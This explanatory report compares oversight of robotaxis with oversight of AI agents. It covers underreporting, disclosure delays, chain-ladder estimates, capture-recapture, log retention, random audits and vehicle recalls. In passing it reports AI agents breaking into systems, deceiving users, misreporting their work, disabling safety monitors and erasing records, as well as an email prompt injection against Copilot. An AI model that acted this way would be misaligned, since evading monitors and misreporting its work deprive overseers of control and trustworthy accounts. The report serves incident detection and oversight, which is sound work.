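### Miles driven and crashes the police never see

For robotaxis, outsiders know the first factor at least where the operator publishes it. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer such crashes over the same distance.

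The human figure starts from police records, which omit unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that the police miss 32% of injury crashes, so dividing the recorded number by 0.68 gives an estimate of the total. Working backwards from the adjusted figure implies that the police recorded about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles.

In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a report for NHTSA, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) estimated that 1.04 million of the 3.27 million US injury crashes in 2019, or 32%, had no police report. The unreported share is much smaller for severe injuries.

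| Outcome | Share missing from police records |
|---|---|
| Crash with damage only | 59.7% |
| Person with a minor injury | 33.9% |
| Person with a moderate injury | 27.2% |
| Person with a serious injury | 6.3% |
| Person with a severe or critical injury, or killed | 0% |

Waymo does not correct its human benchmarks for underreporting of serious injuries or of crashes that set off an air bag. It says that no estimate of unreported air-bag crashes exists. For serious injuries, the correction would probably be small, and leaving it out makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. Waymo's page is inconsistent about damage-only crashes, giving the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The 60% figure matches the one from Blincoe and colleagues.

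These shares come partly from a survey of about 2,300 households in late 2009 and early 2010. NHTSA commissioned the survey, which is now 16 years old, because its previous estimates relied on data that were then 20 to 30 years old. Blincoe and colleagues raised the original injury estimates by about half because those had left out injured people other than the person interviewed.

The share of road injuries that police miss varies widely by place. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, cites research finding that roughly two-thirds of road injuries in Queensland, Australia, had no matching police record. In Hong Kong, police recorded between 57.5% and 59.9% of crashes that required hospital care, but only about a third of those involving children or cyclists. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of underreporting may not fit each city where it operates.

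This uncertainty affects the size of Waymo's advantage but not its existence. Waymo's rate would be 74% lower if the police had recorded every injury crash, and 91% lower if they had missed two-thirds, as in Queensland. The result has also been stable as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study by Waymo researchers that found an 80% reduction after 7.1 million miles, less than 3% of the current total.

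The human benchmark has other weaknesses. It excludes freeways, and its mileage data are annual averages. Waymo therefore cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

The last two factors in the model are close to 1 for robotaxi crashes with injuries because sensors record them and the federal order sets short deadlines. Even a crash with only property damage should reach the regulator within about six weeks.

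Total miles are also the wrong measure of exposure for some failures. To calculate how often a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus, one would need to know how many stopped school buses it encountered. No operator publishes that number, although its cars' cameras may have recorded most of those buses.

### What to count for an agent

There is no agreed unit of exposure for AI agents. One could count tasks, conversations or individual actions, but one task may involve three actions and another 300. The choice of unit can greatly change the estimated rate. Anthropic's scan of about 481 million transcripts found four break-ins, or one per 120 million transcripts. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access, which gives one per 2.3 million. The second rate is more informative, since a model without a connection can't break into anyone's systems, but it applies to the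 company's own records, not to customers' use.

Public collections of incidents have no exposure figures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), probably the largest one devoted to agents, draws on 487 events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. It contains 336 cases in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of them (24%) harmed a real party. That share depends mainly on how each case became public, so it is not the rate at which agent failures cause harm.

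| How the case became public | Cases | Cases with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A vulnerability report | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The table covers the whole registry. If security researchers published another 200 vulnerabilities, the harmful share would fall even if no agent had become safer. Kumar and colleagues found that leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most cases raised the 24% figure to 40%.

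Comparing types of agent is just as misleading. Among the 336 cases, harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents and in 8% of those where a person had to approve the agent's actions. Human approval may prevent harm, but this difference doesn't show that it does. The approval group contains only two cases from real use, one attack and one failure without an attacker, while the fully autonomous group contains 33. Most of the other cases in the approval group are demonstrations and vulnerability reports, which almost never involve actual harm.

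General AI incident databases list very different numbers of incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also lists 5,312 hazards. The two define an incident slightly differently, and the OECD's monitor sometimes includes news stories that describe a general pattern.

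*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that such databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and include too many involving large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI appears in more of its incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That could reflect worse products, more users or more press attention, and the database can't show which of these explains it.

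### Why recent months look safer

Delay makes recent counts too low even when everyone eventually reports. Suppose agents cause 100 harmful events every month, people notice all of them, and half of the reports arrive within 70 days, which IT Brew reported as Manifold's median for public disclosure. The simplest assumption is that each unreported event has the same chance of being reported each day, about 1%. The delay then follows an exponential distribution, and the share reported after *t* days is 1 − 2^(−t/70). That is 26% after 30 days, 59% after 90 and 83% after 180.

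The table shows what an analyst would see on a single day if each month's events had all happened at once. In the last column, harm is assumed to grow by 20% a month instead of staying level.

| Time since the events | Reported, if 100 happen every month | Reported, if harm grows by 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 83 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| 150 days | 77 of 100 | 93 of 120 |
| 120 days | 70 of 100 | 100 of 144 |
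| 90 days | 59 of 100 | 102 of 173 |
| 60 days | 45 of 100 | 93 of 207 |
| 30 days | 26 of 100 | 64 of 249 |

In the middle column, reports fall by more than two-thirds although nothing has changed. A company that introduced a safeguard five months ago could take the drop as proof that the safeguard worked. In the last column, harm rises two and a half times while reports level off and then drop.

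An analyst who knows the delay can correct for it by dividing each month's count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. The 26 reports from the latest month then give an estimate of about 100 events. But the correction is unreliable for recent events. If 100 events actually occurred in each month, chance alone would typically put the estimate between about 67 and 133 for the latest month, compared with 91 to 109 for six months ago.

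The delay is also hard to measure, because a median taken from disclosed cases is too short. A ledger compiled in October can include a September event that took a week to come to light, but not one that will take a year. Epidemiologists call this right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from early 2020, when researchers estimated the average time between catching COVID-19 and showing symptoms at 3.49 days. People with long incubation periods had not fallen ill yet, and correcting for these missing cases raised the average to 4.69 days. The uncorrected figure suggested that a quarantine of 10 days would cover 99% of cases, when 14 were necessary.

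The error could be at least as large for agents. Manifold's ledger covers about 16 months. If harmful events had occurred at a steady rate and the true median delay were 100 days, the disclosed cases would show a median of about 70. Growth widens the gap because more of the events are recent, and recent events are visible only if they were reported quickly. If harmful events had been doubling every six months, a measured median of 70 days would imply a true median of at least 115. Charniga and colleagues cite a study by Park and others, which found that the underestimate can reach 50% in a fast-growing epidemic with relatively long delays. Charniga's team recommends publishing both the corrected and the uncorrected figures.

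These calculations assume a constant daily chance of discovery, which is unrealistic for 2026 because the Hugging Face attack prompted searches of old records. The 70-day figure therefore partly reflects one burst of searching and may not predict how long it will take to discover the next incident.

### Claims incurred but not reported

Insurers face the same problem when they set aside money for accidents that have happened but haven't led to claims yet. Actuaries call these losses "incurred but not reported". The chain-ladder method, a standard way to estimate them, uses how earlier claims arrived over time instead of assuming a formula for the delay.

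The invented figures below apply it to agent incidents. Each row covers the events of one quarter and shows how many people had reported them after one quarter, two quarters and so on.

| Quarter of the event | After 1 quarter | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Projected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 70 | 90 | 99 | 99 |
| Second | 50 | 90 | 110 | | 121 |
| Third | 60 | 110 | | | 151 |
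| Fourth | 50 | | | | 124 |

Reports for the first three quarters grew from 150 in the first column to 270 in the second, a factor of 1.8. Reports for the first two quarters grew from 160 in the second column to 200 in the third, a factor of 1.25. Reports for the first quarter grew from 90 in the third column to 99 in the fourth, a factor of 1.1. The fourth quarter has 50 reports so far, and multiplying them by all three factors gives an estimate of about 124.

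People have reported 369 of a projected 495 events, so about 126 reports are still to come. Reported events fell by more than half between the third and fourth quarters, from 110 to 50, but projected totals fell by only 18%.

*Chapter 14 Loss Reserving*, from an open actuarial textbook, also covers the actuary Thomas Mack's version of this method and other statistical models. These add a margin of error, which matters here because the fourth quarter's projection multiplies a small number by nearly 2.5.

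The chain ladder works only if future reports arrive in the same pattern as past ones. The 2026 searches would have broken that pattern by producing reports of events from many earlier months at once. The method would treat this burst as ordinary growth and apply the same growth to the newest events, predicting too many because the searches had already found many of them. The table also assumes that no reports arrive after the fourth quarter, which is false for errors like a wrong pension date that an employee discovers at retirement.

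A more basic limit is that the method estimates only late reports. Events that nobody notices never enter the table, and a quarter with no reports gets a projection of zero, however much harm occurred.

### Two lists and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains how the same method can estimate the number of disease cases, including those nobody reported. Each reporting system acts as a catch, and a case that appears in two systems is like a tagged fish caught again.

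Suppose one list contains 40 agent incidents, another contains 30, and 12 appear on both. The second list includes 12 of the first list's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, there are 100 in total. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the overlap. The lists contain 58 different incidents between them, so 42 would be on neither.

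The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Lists compiled from the same press reports violate this assumption. If journalists covered only 50 of the 100 incidents and both lists draw on their articles, a list of 40 and a list of 30 will share about 24. The formula then gives 50, the number of incidents the press covered, instead of the 100 that happened.

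Blincoe and colleagues reproduce survey results that can be used to test the formula, because the survey asked people about crashes they had reported to nobody. Among damaged vehicles whose occupants were unhurt, owners reported 64.2% to the police, 78.8% to an insurer and 58.4% to both. Applying the formula to those figures gives an estimate of about 2% of cases missing from both lists, but the survey found 15.3%. The likely reason is that drivers tend to report serious damage, such as a crushed door, to both the police and the insurer, and a scratch to neither.

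Agent incidents probably behave the same way, because databases tend to list the same dramatic failures and miss errors such as a wrong ledger entry. Some databases also reuse each other's entries. Kumar and colleagues note that the MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies entries from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would make it look as if almost no incidents were missing. Their own registry began with 602 entries from 17 kinds of source and had 487 after they merged duplicates. They warn that the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many incidents went undisclosed, because the sources overlap and are not random samples.

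A third list lets researchers estimate how strongly two of the lists depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three, but found only one study in its review that had used that many. A third list may not help if all three come from the same news coverage. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, quotes a warning that the assumption of independence cannot be tested directly.

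The best lists of agent incidents would come from people with different reasons to look, such as a developer reading transcripts and victims checking their own accounts. The victims' list is nearly empty at present. None of the Indian organisations that the agents reached had noticed, so the overlap there was zero and the formula gives no estimate. Very small overlaps give unreliable estimates, since lists of ten and six incidents imply a total of 60 if they share one incident but 30 if they share two. A random audit of agents' work would supply a list that doesn't depend on anyone noticing harm first.

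Even a good estimate of the number of incidents would not show how much harm they caused. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates both the number of deadly incidents at sea that no reporting system recorded and the number of deaths in them. For AI agents, unrecorded incidents probably cause smaller losses on average than recorded ones, so multiplying the number of unrecorded incidents by the average recorded loss would overestimate the total.

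### Delay and the working life of a model

The importance of a 70-day delay depends on how long people keep using the model that caused the harm. Developers now often replace their leading models within months. Anthropic's January 2026 break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August, after it had already disclosed a break-in by the next version, Opus 4.7. Businesses may keep an older model longer, especially if they have built software around it.

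If people use a model at a constant rate until it is replaced, the exponential delay also gives the share of its harmful events discovered by then. The second column uses the measured median delay, and the third uses the longer median that would be correct if events had happened at a steady rate. Both columns leave out events that nobody ever notices.

| Time in use | Known on the last day, median delay 70 days | Known on the last day, median delay 100 days |
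|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 34% | 26% |
| 6 months | 53% | 43% |
| 12 months | 73% | 64% |

If a model is retired after three months, roughly two-thirds or more of the harm that people will eventually notice is still unknown at that point. Reports of that harm arrive too late to change how anyone used the model. Waymo, by contrast, changed its software on the day one of its cars tried to pass the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280. The change did not prevent three entries into closed lanes a few days later, but Waymo learned of those too while the cars were still running.

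Replacement also makes new models look safer than old ones. After 30 days, only 13% of a new model's eventual reports have arrived, compared with 73% for a model that has been in use for a year. If both caused harm at the same rate per task, the new one would look more than five times safer. A company choosing between them should compare the reports each had received after the same number of days and the same amount of use.

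Late reports are still useful when the cause outlasts the model. A fault in one version's training may not carry over to the next, but a business that gives its agent too many passwords will probably give them to the replacement as well. Anthropic took up to three months to find the break-ins that began in April, and the open internet connection that allowed them would still have been there for the next model it tested.

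## Logs, audits and active checks in place of witnesses

If the software an AI agent works in keeps a complete record, there is little need for witnesses. Every file the agent opens, message it sends and payment it makes passes through a computer that can save a copy. A company can therefore replay the agent's whole working day, which nobody can do for a street from every angle. On this view, agents should be easier to oversee than robotaxis, and the late discoveries of 2026 show only that companies failed to look.

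### METR's 44 incidents

The best evidence for this view comes from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if companies had used it.

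METR took 18 cases from its own tests of what models can do, picking the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

It graded each case for overreach and for deception on four-tier scales. The tier depends on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within its task, further up it gets round routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each case within its tier, including the seven of the 44 cases that involved its own behaviour.

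The larger weakness is that METR could list only cases that somebody had caught. An agent that successfully erased its traces would be missing, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not notice. The catalogue, part of a report published in May 2026, also predates more recent disclosures. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring, and outside researchers described agents erasing records, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* in The Indian Express.

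The catalogue also covers only deliberate acts. A monitor that looks for agents breaking rules would not flag the agent that put the wrong account number in the manufacturer's ledger, because changing account numbers was that agent's job. To catch the error, someone would have to keep a record of the change, trace it to the right agent, and check it against the correct number.

### Keeping the record long enough

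Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator needs. Activity logs should cover all the system's inputs and outputs, including the user's instructions, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning and its actions. System documentation should identify the exact version and what changed between versions. Records of the agent's tool use should show each request, the response and any errors. Ezell and colleagues would include the less sensitive parts in the incident report and have developers and the companies that deploy agents keep the rest for investigators who ask.

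EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, illustrates the need for detailed logs. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public notices described the attack, but outsiders could not tell why the assistant followed the instructions without seeing the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

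The same applies to ordinary mistakes. If an agent enters the wrong account number in a supplier's record, a log entry showing only that the record was updated won't help a reviewer find the error. If the log also contains the supplier's letter, the reviewer can check the number against it in a few seconds.

Logs are often deleted before anyone needs them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If incidents came to light on the schedule implied by Manifold's 70-day median, a 30-day log would still exist for only 26% of them. A 90-day log would cover 59% and a six-month log 83%. These shares are rough, because incidents are discovered before they are disclosed and the ledger omits the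 slowest cases. In the ledger example, a 30-day log would expire on about the day the manufacturer paid the wrong firm, a month before anyone found the mistake.

EU law requires logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on security incidents involving agents, says that period may end before anyone recognises an attack built up in small steps.

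The victim's logs expire too. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar puts typical retention at 90 days, and says Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. By the article's count, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after 81 days. If logs were kept for 90 days, Australia would have had six days left to search them and the police would have had nine.

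Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping all records for a default period, and for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can use someone's shopping account. This is a sensible compromise because payment errors tend to surface late.

### Connecting the action to the agent

If an agent uses an employee's account instead of its own, the company's systems record everything it does under the employee's name. When a developer's agent posted a utility company's billing records online, the site's log would have appeared to show the developer uploading pictures.

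Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what an incident report about an agent should contain, including the agent's identity, the digital keys it used, and the full chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task. The list has separate entries for what the agent was allowed to do and what it did. For example, a company may believe that a person approves every payment when the agent has been making them alone. Even a detailed log can be hard to interpret, since an entry recording a click at some point on a web page does not show that the agent pressed "approve". When several agents work together, differences between their clocks can make it unclear what happened first.

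Many companies couldn't compile such a report because they don't know which agents they have. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had found unknown AI agents on their systems. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in a high figure. But if nobody has registered an agent, probably nobody reads any logs it keeps.

The most useful record of an agent's actions may be the one kept by the system it acts on. An agent can misreport its own work, as happened in 37% of the coding reports Yang and colleagues examined, but it does not write the bank's log of incoming payment instructions. The TechRadar article recommends checking an agent's account of its actions against such logs. It also recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential. A bank's or cloud provider's log would then show which agent acted, and the company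 could cut off one agent without locking out an employee.

### How long a random review takes

In most of the 2026 test incidents, the developers had records that no one had read. OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems unnoticed for two months before the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

An ordinary review can take months to catch a silent error. Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 0.2% of them are wrong without anything visibly failing, which makes two silent errors a day. A reviewer checks a random 1% of the actions and recognises half of the errors she sees. The chance that any one action is wrong, gets reviewed and is recognised as wrong is 0.002 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 100,000. The first catch therefore takes 100 days on average, and by then the agent has made about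 200 errors. In one case out of 20, the reviewer will still have caught nothing after 300 days.

| Change to the example | Average days to first catch | Errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 |
| Reviewer recognises every error she sees | 50 | 100 |
| Reviewer checks 5% of actions | 20 | 40 |
| Reviewer does both | 10 | 20 |
| Agent takes twice as many actions, and the reviewer still checks 1% | 50 | 200 |
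| Agent takes twice as many actions, and the reviewer still checks ten a day | 100 | 400 |
| Agent makes a tenth as many errors | 1,000 | 200 |

The average number of errors an agent makes before reviewers catch one depends only on the share of actions they review and the share of errors they recognise. A more reliable agent does less harm each day, but reviewers take longer to catch an error. With a tenth as many errors, catching the first one takes nearly three years on average, longer than most companies are likely to use one model.

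A clean record is therefore weak evidence that an agent makes few errors. After 300 days without finding an error, the reviewer has checked 3,000 actions. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, that puts the rate of errors she would recognise below about 0.1%, and the rate of all errors below about 0.2%. The company still couldn't rule out that its agent had made 600 errors.

Recognising half of the errors could also mean that she always recognises one type, such as a payment to a closed account, and never recognises another. The first catch would still take 100 days on average, but she would never find the second type, however many actions she checked.

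Choosing what to review helps more than reviewing slightly more of everything. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends the strongest checks where the stakes are high, the action is hard to undo, or the agent can freely choose its tools. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily actions change payment details or delete records, and their error rate is also 0.2%. If the reviewer checks all 50, she catches her first serious error after about 20 days, by which time the agent has made two. If she instead checks a random 5% of all actions, it takes about 400 days, and the agent has made 40 by then. She should still spend some time on a random sample, since the company may have misjudged which actions are serious.

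Once a reviewer catches one error, the company also knows what to search for. If the 200 errors share a cause, the company can use a complete log to find most of them in an afternoon. Without the log, it can correct only the error the reviewer caught.

### Checks that do not wait for a complaint

Software can compare an agent's work with an independent record far faster than a person can. If the manufacturer had automatically compared its ledger with every supplier's monthly statement, the missing $4,200 would have shown up on the first statement after the payment. The comparison fails if the agent's mistake has reached both records, as it had with the ledger and the bank statement.

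A company can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by slipping, say, 40 known errors into the queue and counting how many they find. If they find 18, they recognise about 45%, give or take roughly 15 points, and the company can use that figure in the arithmetic above instead of guessing. Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones, because whoever invents them already knows what a mistake looks like, so the estimate is probably too high.

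The October 2026 US guidance recommends a similar technique for agents. According to The Vanguard USA, it advises placing "canaries", or decoys, where only an agent that has left its permitted area could reach them. It also tells companies to test their monitors by attacking them, and to confirm that logging works before restarting agents after an incident. Canaries can help detect an agent that breaks into a system, but not one that enters a wrong number in a ledger it is supposed to edit.

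Random audits are slow to catch a first error, but they can estimate how often errors occur, which complaints can't do. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, collects cases of AI systems evading their users' control. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 cases in 2026, including over 300 in July, almost twice as many as in June. But the observatory relies on posts about incidents on X, most of them by software developers, and says its count is probably too low. The July rise could reflect more misbehaviour, more use or more interest after the Hugging Face attack, and auditing a fixed random sample each month would help separate these causes.

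In one of the observatory's cases, an Australian gym member's personal agent apparently removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. The person removed would have seen only a shorter list or a full class. A message from the gym asking whether they had meant to cancel would have exposed the removal the same day.

Asking the people affected works best for diffuse harm, which complaints are least likely to reveal. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers and its agent wrongly takes one dollar from 10,000 of them. Few will complain, but a random sample of 50 customers will almost certainly include a victim. Even if only half of the sampled victims recognise the wrong charge when the company shows it to them, the company still has a 92% chance of finding out. The sample would almost certainly miss a harm to just one customer, but a customer who loses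 $10,000 is likely to complain.

Companies also need to hear from people they would not think to contact. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) tells developers to set up channels through which affected outsiders can report control incidents. Such a channel helps only people who know which company's agent affected them, and the German wiki's administrator did not know.

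### From side-effect reports to health records

Drug regulators had a similar problem with side effects. After approving a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied heavily on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report harm. Doctors report voluntarily, and only if they suspect the drug. They suspect it when a patient gets a rash the day after the first pill, but often don't when a 65-year-old has a heart attack, because many people that age have heart attacks anyway.

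Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how long this can take. The FDA approved it in May 1999. A trial published in November 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib than among those taking an older drug, naproxen, but this could have been because naproxen protected the heart. Merck sold rofecoxib for more than five years before withdrawing it on 30 September 2004, after another trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

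David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues then published a study in *The Lancet* in 2005 of the health records of about 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a California health plan. They found a higher risk of serious heart disease with rofecoxib than with a rival painkiller. The records covered 1999 to 2001, so much of the evidence had existed for almost three years before the withdrawal. An earlier search could have prompted a trial sooner, though it might not have settled the question, since patients who received rofecoxib may have differed from those who received the rival drug.

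In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to build a system that actively searches for such patterns. That system, Sentinel, began as a pilot and became fully operational in 2016. Insurers and health-care organisations keep their patients' records, run the FDA's queries on their own computers and send back summary results. The FDA can therefore search without waiting for a doctor to suspect a problem and without holding everyone's medical history.

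A regulator could query agent logs in the same way. It might ask firms how many supplier bank details their agents changed last quarter, and how many of those changes were reversed within 90 days. A sudden rise among firms using one model would justify a closer look, even if none of them had noticed anything unusual.

Sentinel depends on participants storing records in a common format, which agents lack. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises submissions to the US standards agency, several of which describe logging standards as underdeveloped. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May asked for common formats for documenting incidents. Medical records also capture both the treatment and the harm, because a pharmacy records the prescription and a hospital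 records the heart attack, each for its own reasons. A common format would not provide this for agents, since there may be no system that records an agent's payment to a stranger as a harm.

### Cost, privacy and shared blind spots

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking ten takes 50 minutes and checking all of them takes about 83 hours. Having people check everything would also cancel most of the savings from using an agent.

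Complete logs also create risks, because they contain customers' messages, personal details and whatever else the agent read. The coding assistant that read a file of live passwords in ten sessions would have copied them into a complete log ten times. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to cover the digital keys an agent used, but also warn about leaks from the reports. Recording an identifier for each key, rather than the key itself, would usually serve the same purpose.

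To protect privacy, they suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text. These reports would be safer to publish but less informative, like the robotaxi crash reports that omit the narrative. It would be better to publish the categories and let investigators read the full account.

Independent auditors could read what the public can't, if companies give them enough access. OpenAI limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack to one week of events and let the outside researchers into its offices for only a few days. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

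An AI reviewer can read everything cheaply. Suppose one checks all 1,000 daily actions, finds 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct actions. It produces about 12 alerts a day, of which one or two are real. A person who checks those alerts and recognises only half of the errors among them will confirm about 0.8 errors a day. The same person checking a random sample of ten actions a day would confirm about one error every 100 days.

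That gain depends on the AI reviewer noticing the agent's errors. METR analysed the Hugging Face attack using models similar to the ones involved, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis. The Indian Express quotes him as calling it "very credulous". Anthropic's AI-run search of its test records missed a whole set of transcripts. Adding a second AI reviewer doesn't necessarily help. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if they make the same ones.

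A company can reduce the overlap by using a model from a different developer, or by showing the reviewer the agent's actions and source documents without its reasoning. People would still need to check a random sample of the actions the AI reviewer cleared. In the example, the AI reviewer misses about two of the agent's errors every five days. A person checking ten cleared actions a day would take almost 500 days, on average, to catch the first one.

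## Recalls of robotaxi software and the lack of an equivalent for AI agents

When a reviewer discovers that an AI agent has been entering wrong account numbers, the business using it can correct its own records and change the agent's instructions. But it usually can't change the model, and it has no way to warn other businesses whose agents may be making the same mistake. US carmakers have had to warn customers about safety defects since 1966 and fix the defects for free since 1974. These recalls now also cover driving software.

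### How a vehicle recall works

US law defines a defect broadly, as any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. It requires a recall if the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury, even if nobody has been hurt and nothing has broken. Software that runs exactly as written can therefore be defective if it drives dangerously.

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. The report describes the defect, the number of vehicles affected, how the company identified them, what it knew and when, and what it will do about the problem. NHTSA can also investigate a suspected defect and order a recall if the manufacturer refuses to conduct one. Most companies file before NHTSA orders a recall, sometimes during an investigation.

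The manufacturer then has to find the owners through state registration records and write to them. Owners are supposed to take their cars to a dealer, but many never do. The manufacturer reports its progress to NHTSA every quarter. For an earlier Waymo recall, NHTSA required eight consecutive reports and reminded the company that it could not sell equipment with a known safety defect until it had applied the remedy.

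A recall can begin before a repair exists. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because the cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. The remedy was still under development (NHTSA, 2026).

If the hazard seems to continue after the remedy, NHTSA can open a recall query to assess whether the remedy was adequate. A query is not a finding that the remedy failed, but it can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

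### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA aired video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The car came out of a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm on the other side.

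NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only the incident in the media report. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the investigators thought it very likely there had been others.

That month, Waymo engineers analysing a rise in such events found a cause in an update released on 20 August, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. On 30 October a Waymo committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and it reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November, according to the recall report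 that NHTSA published.

The Austin school district kept its own count of illegal passes. It had installed BusPatrol, a commercial camera system for school buses, according to School Transportation News. In a letter of 20 November, the district listed 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them in November after Waymo said it had updated its software. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. It called the updates "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", according to Government Technology.

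The five November cases were weaker evidence than the district supposed, because the update was still reaching cars until 17 November and some of the cars involved may have had the old software. A pass on 1 December was harder to explain that way. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car went by. Waymo said its updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

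After NHTSA saw the district's letter, its head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether the company had stopped driving at those hours, had a software fix, and planned to file a recall for the fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The last question mattered because a company can remotely change how its cars drive without telling anyone, whereas a recall puts the fault, the affected software and the dates on the public record.

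Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. Three days later the company announced it, said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The formal report is dated 10 December. If the five-working-day deadline ran from the board's decision, the report was due on 9 December and was a day late. Both dates are public, so anyone can check this.

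The recall covered 3,067 driving systems in cars that could operate without a driver and had run the software released between 20 August and 5 November. Waymo owned every car, so it could identify them from its own records and had no other owners to notify. Every car already had the update by the time Waymo filed the report.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally. One did so on 12 January 2026 after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The National Transportation Safety Board later investigated another illegal pass on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

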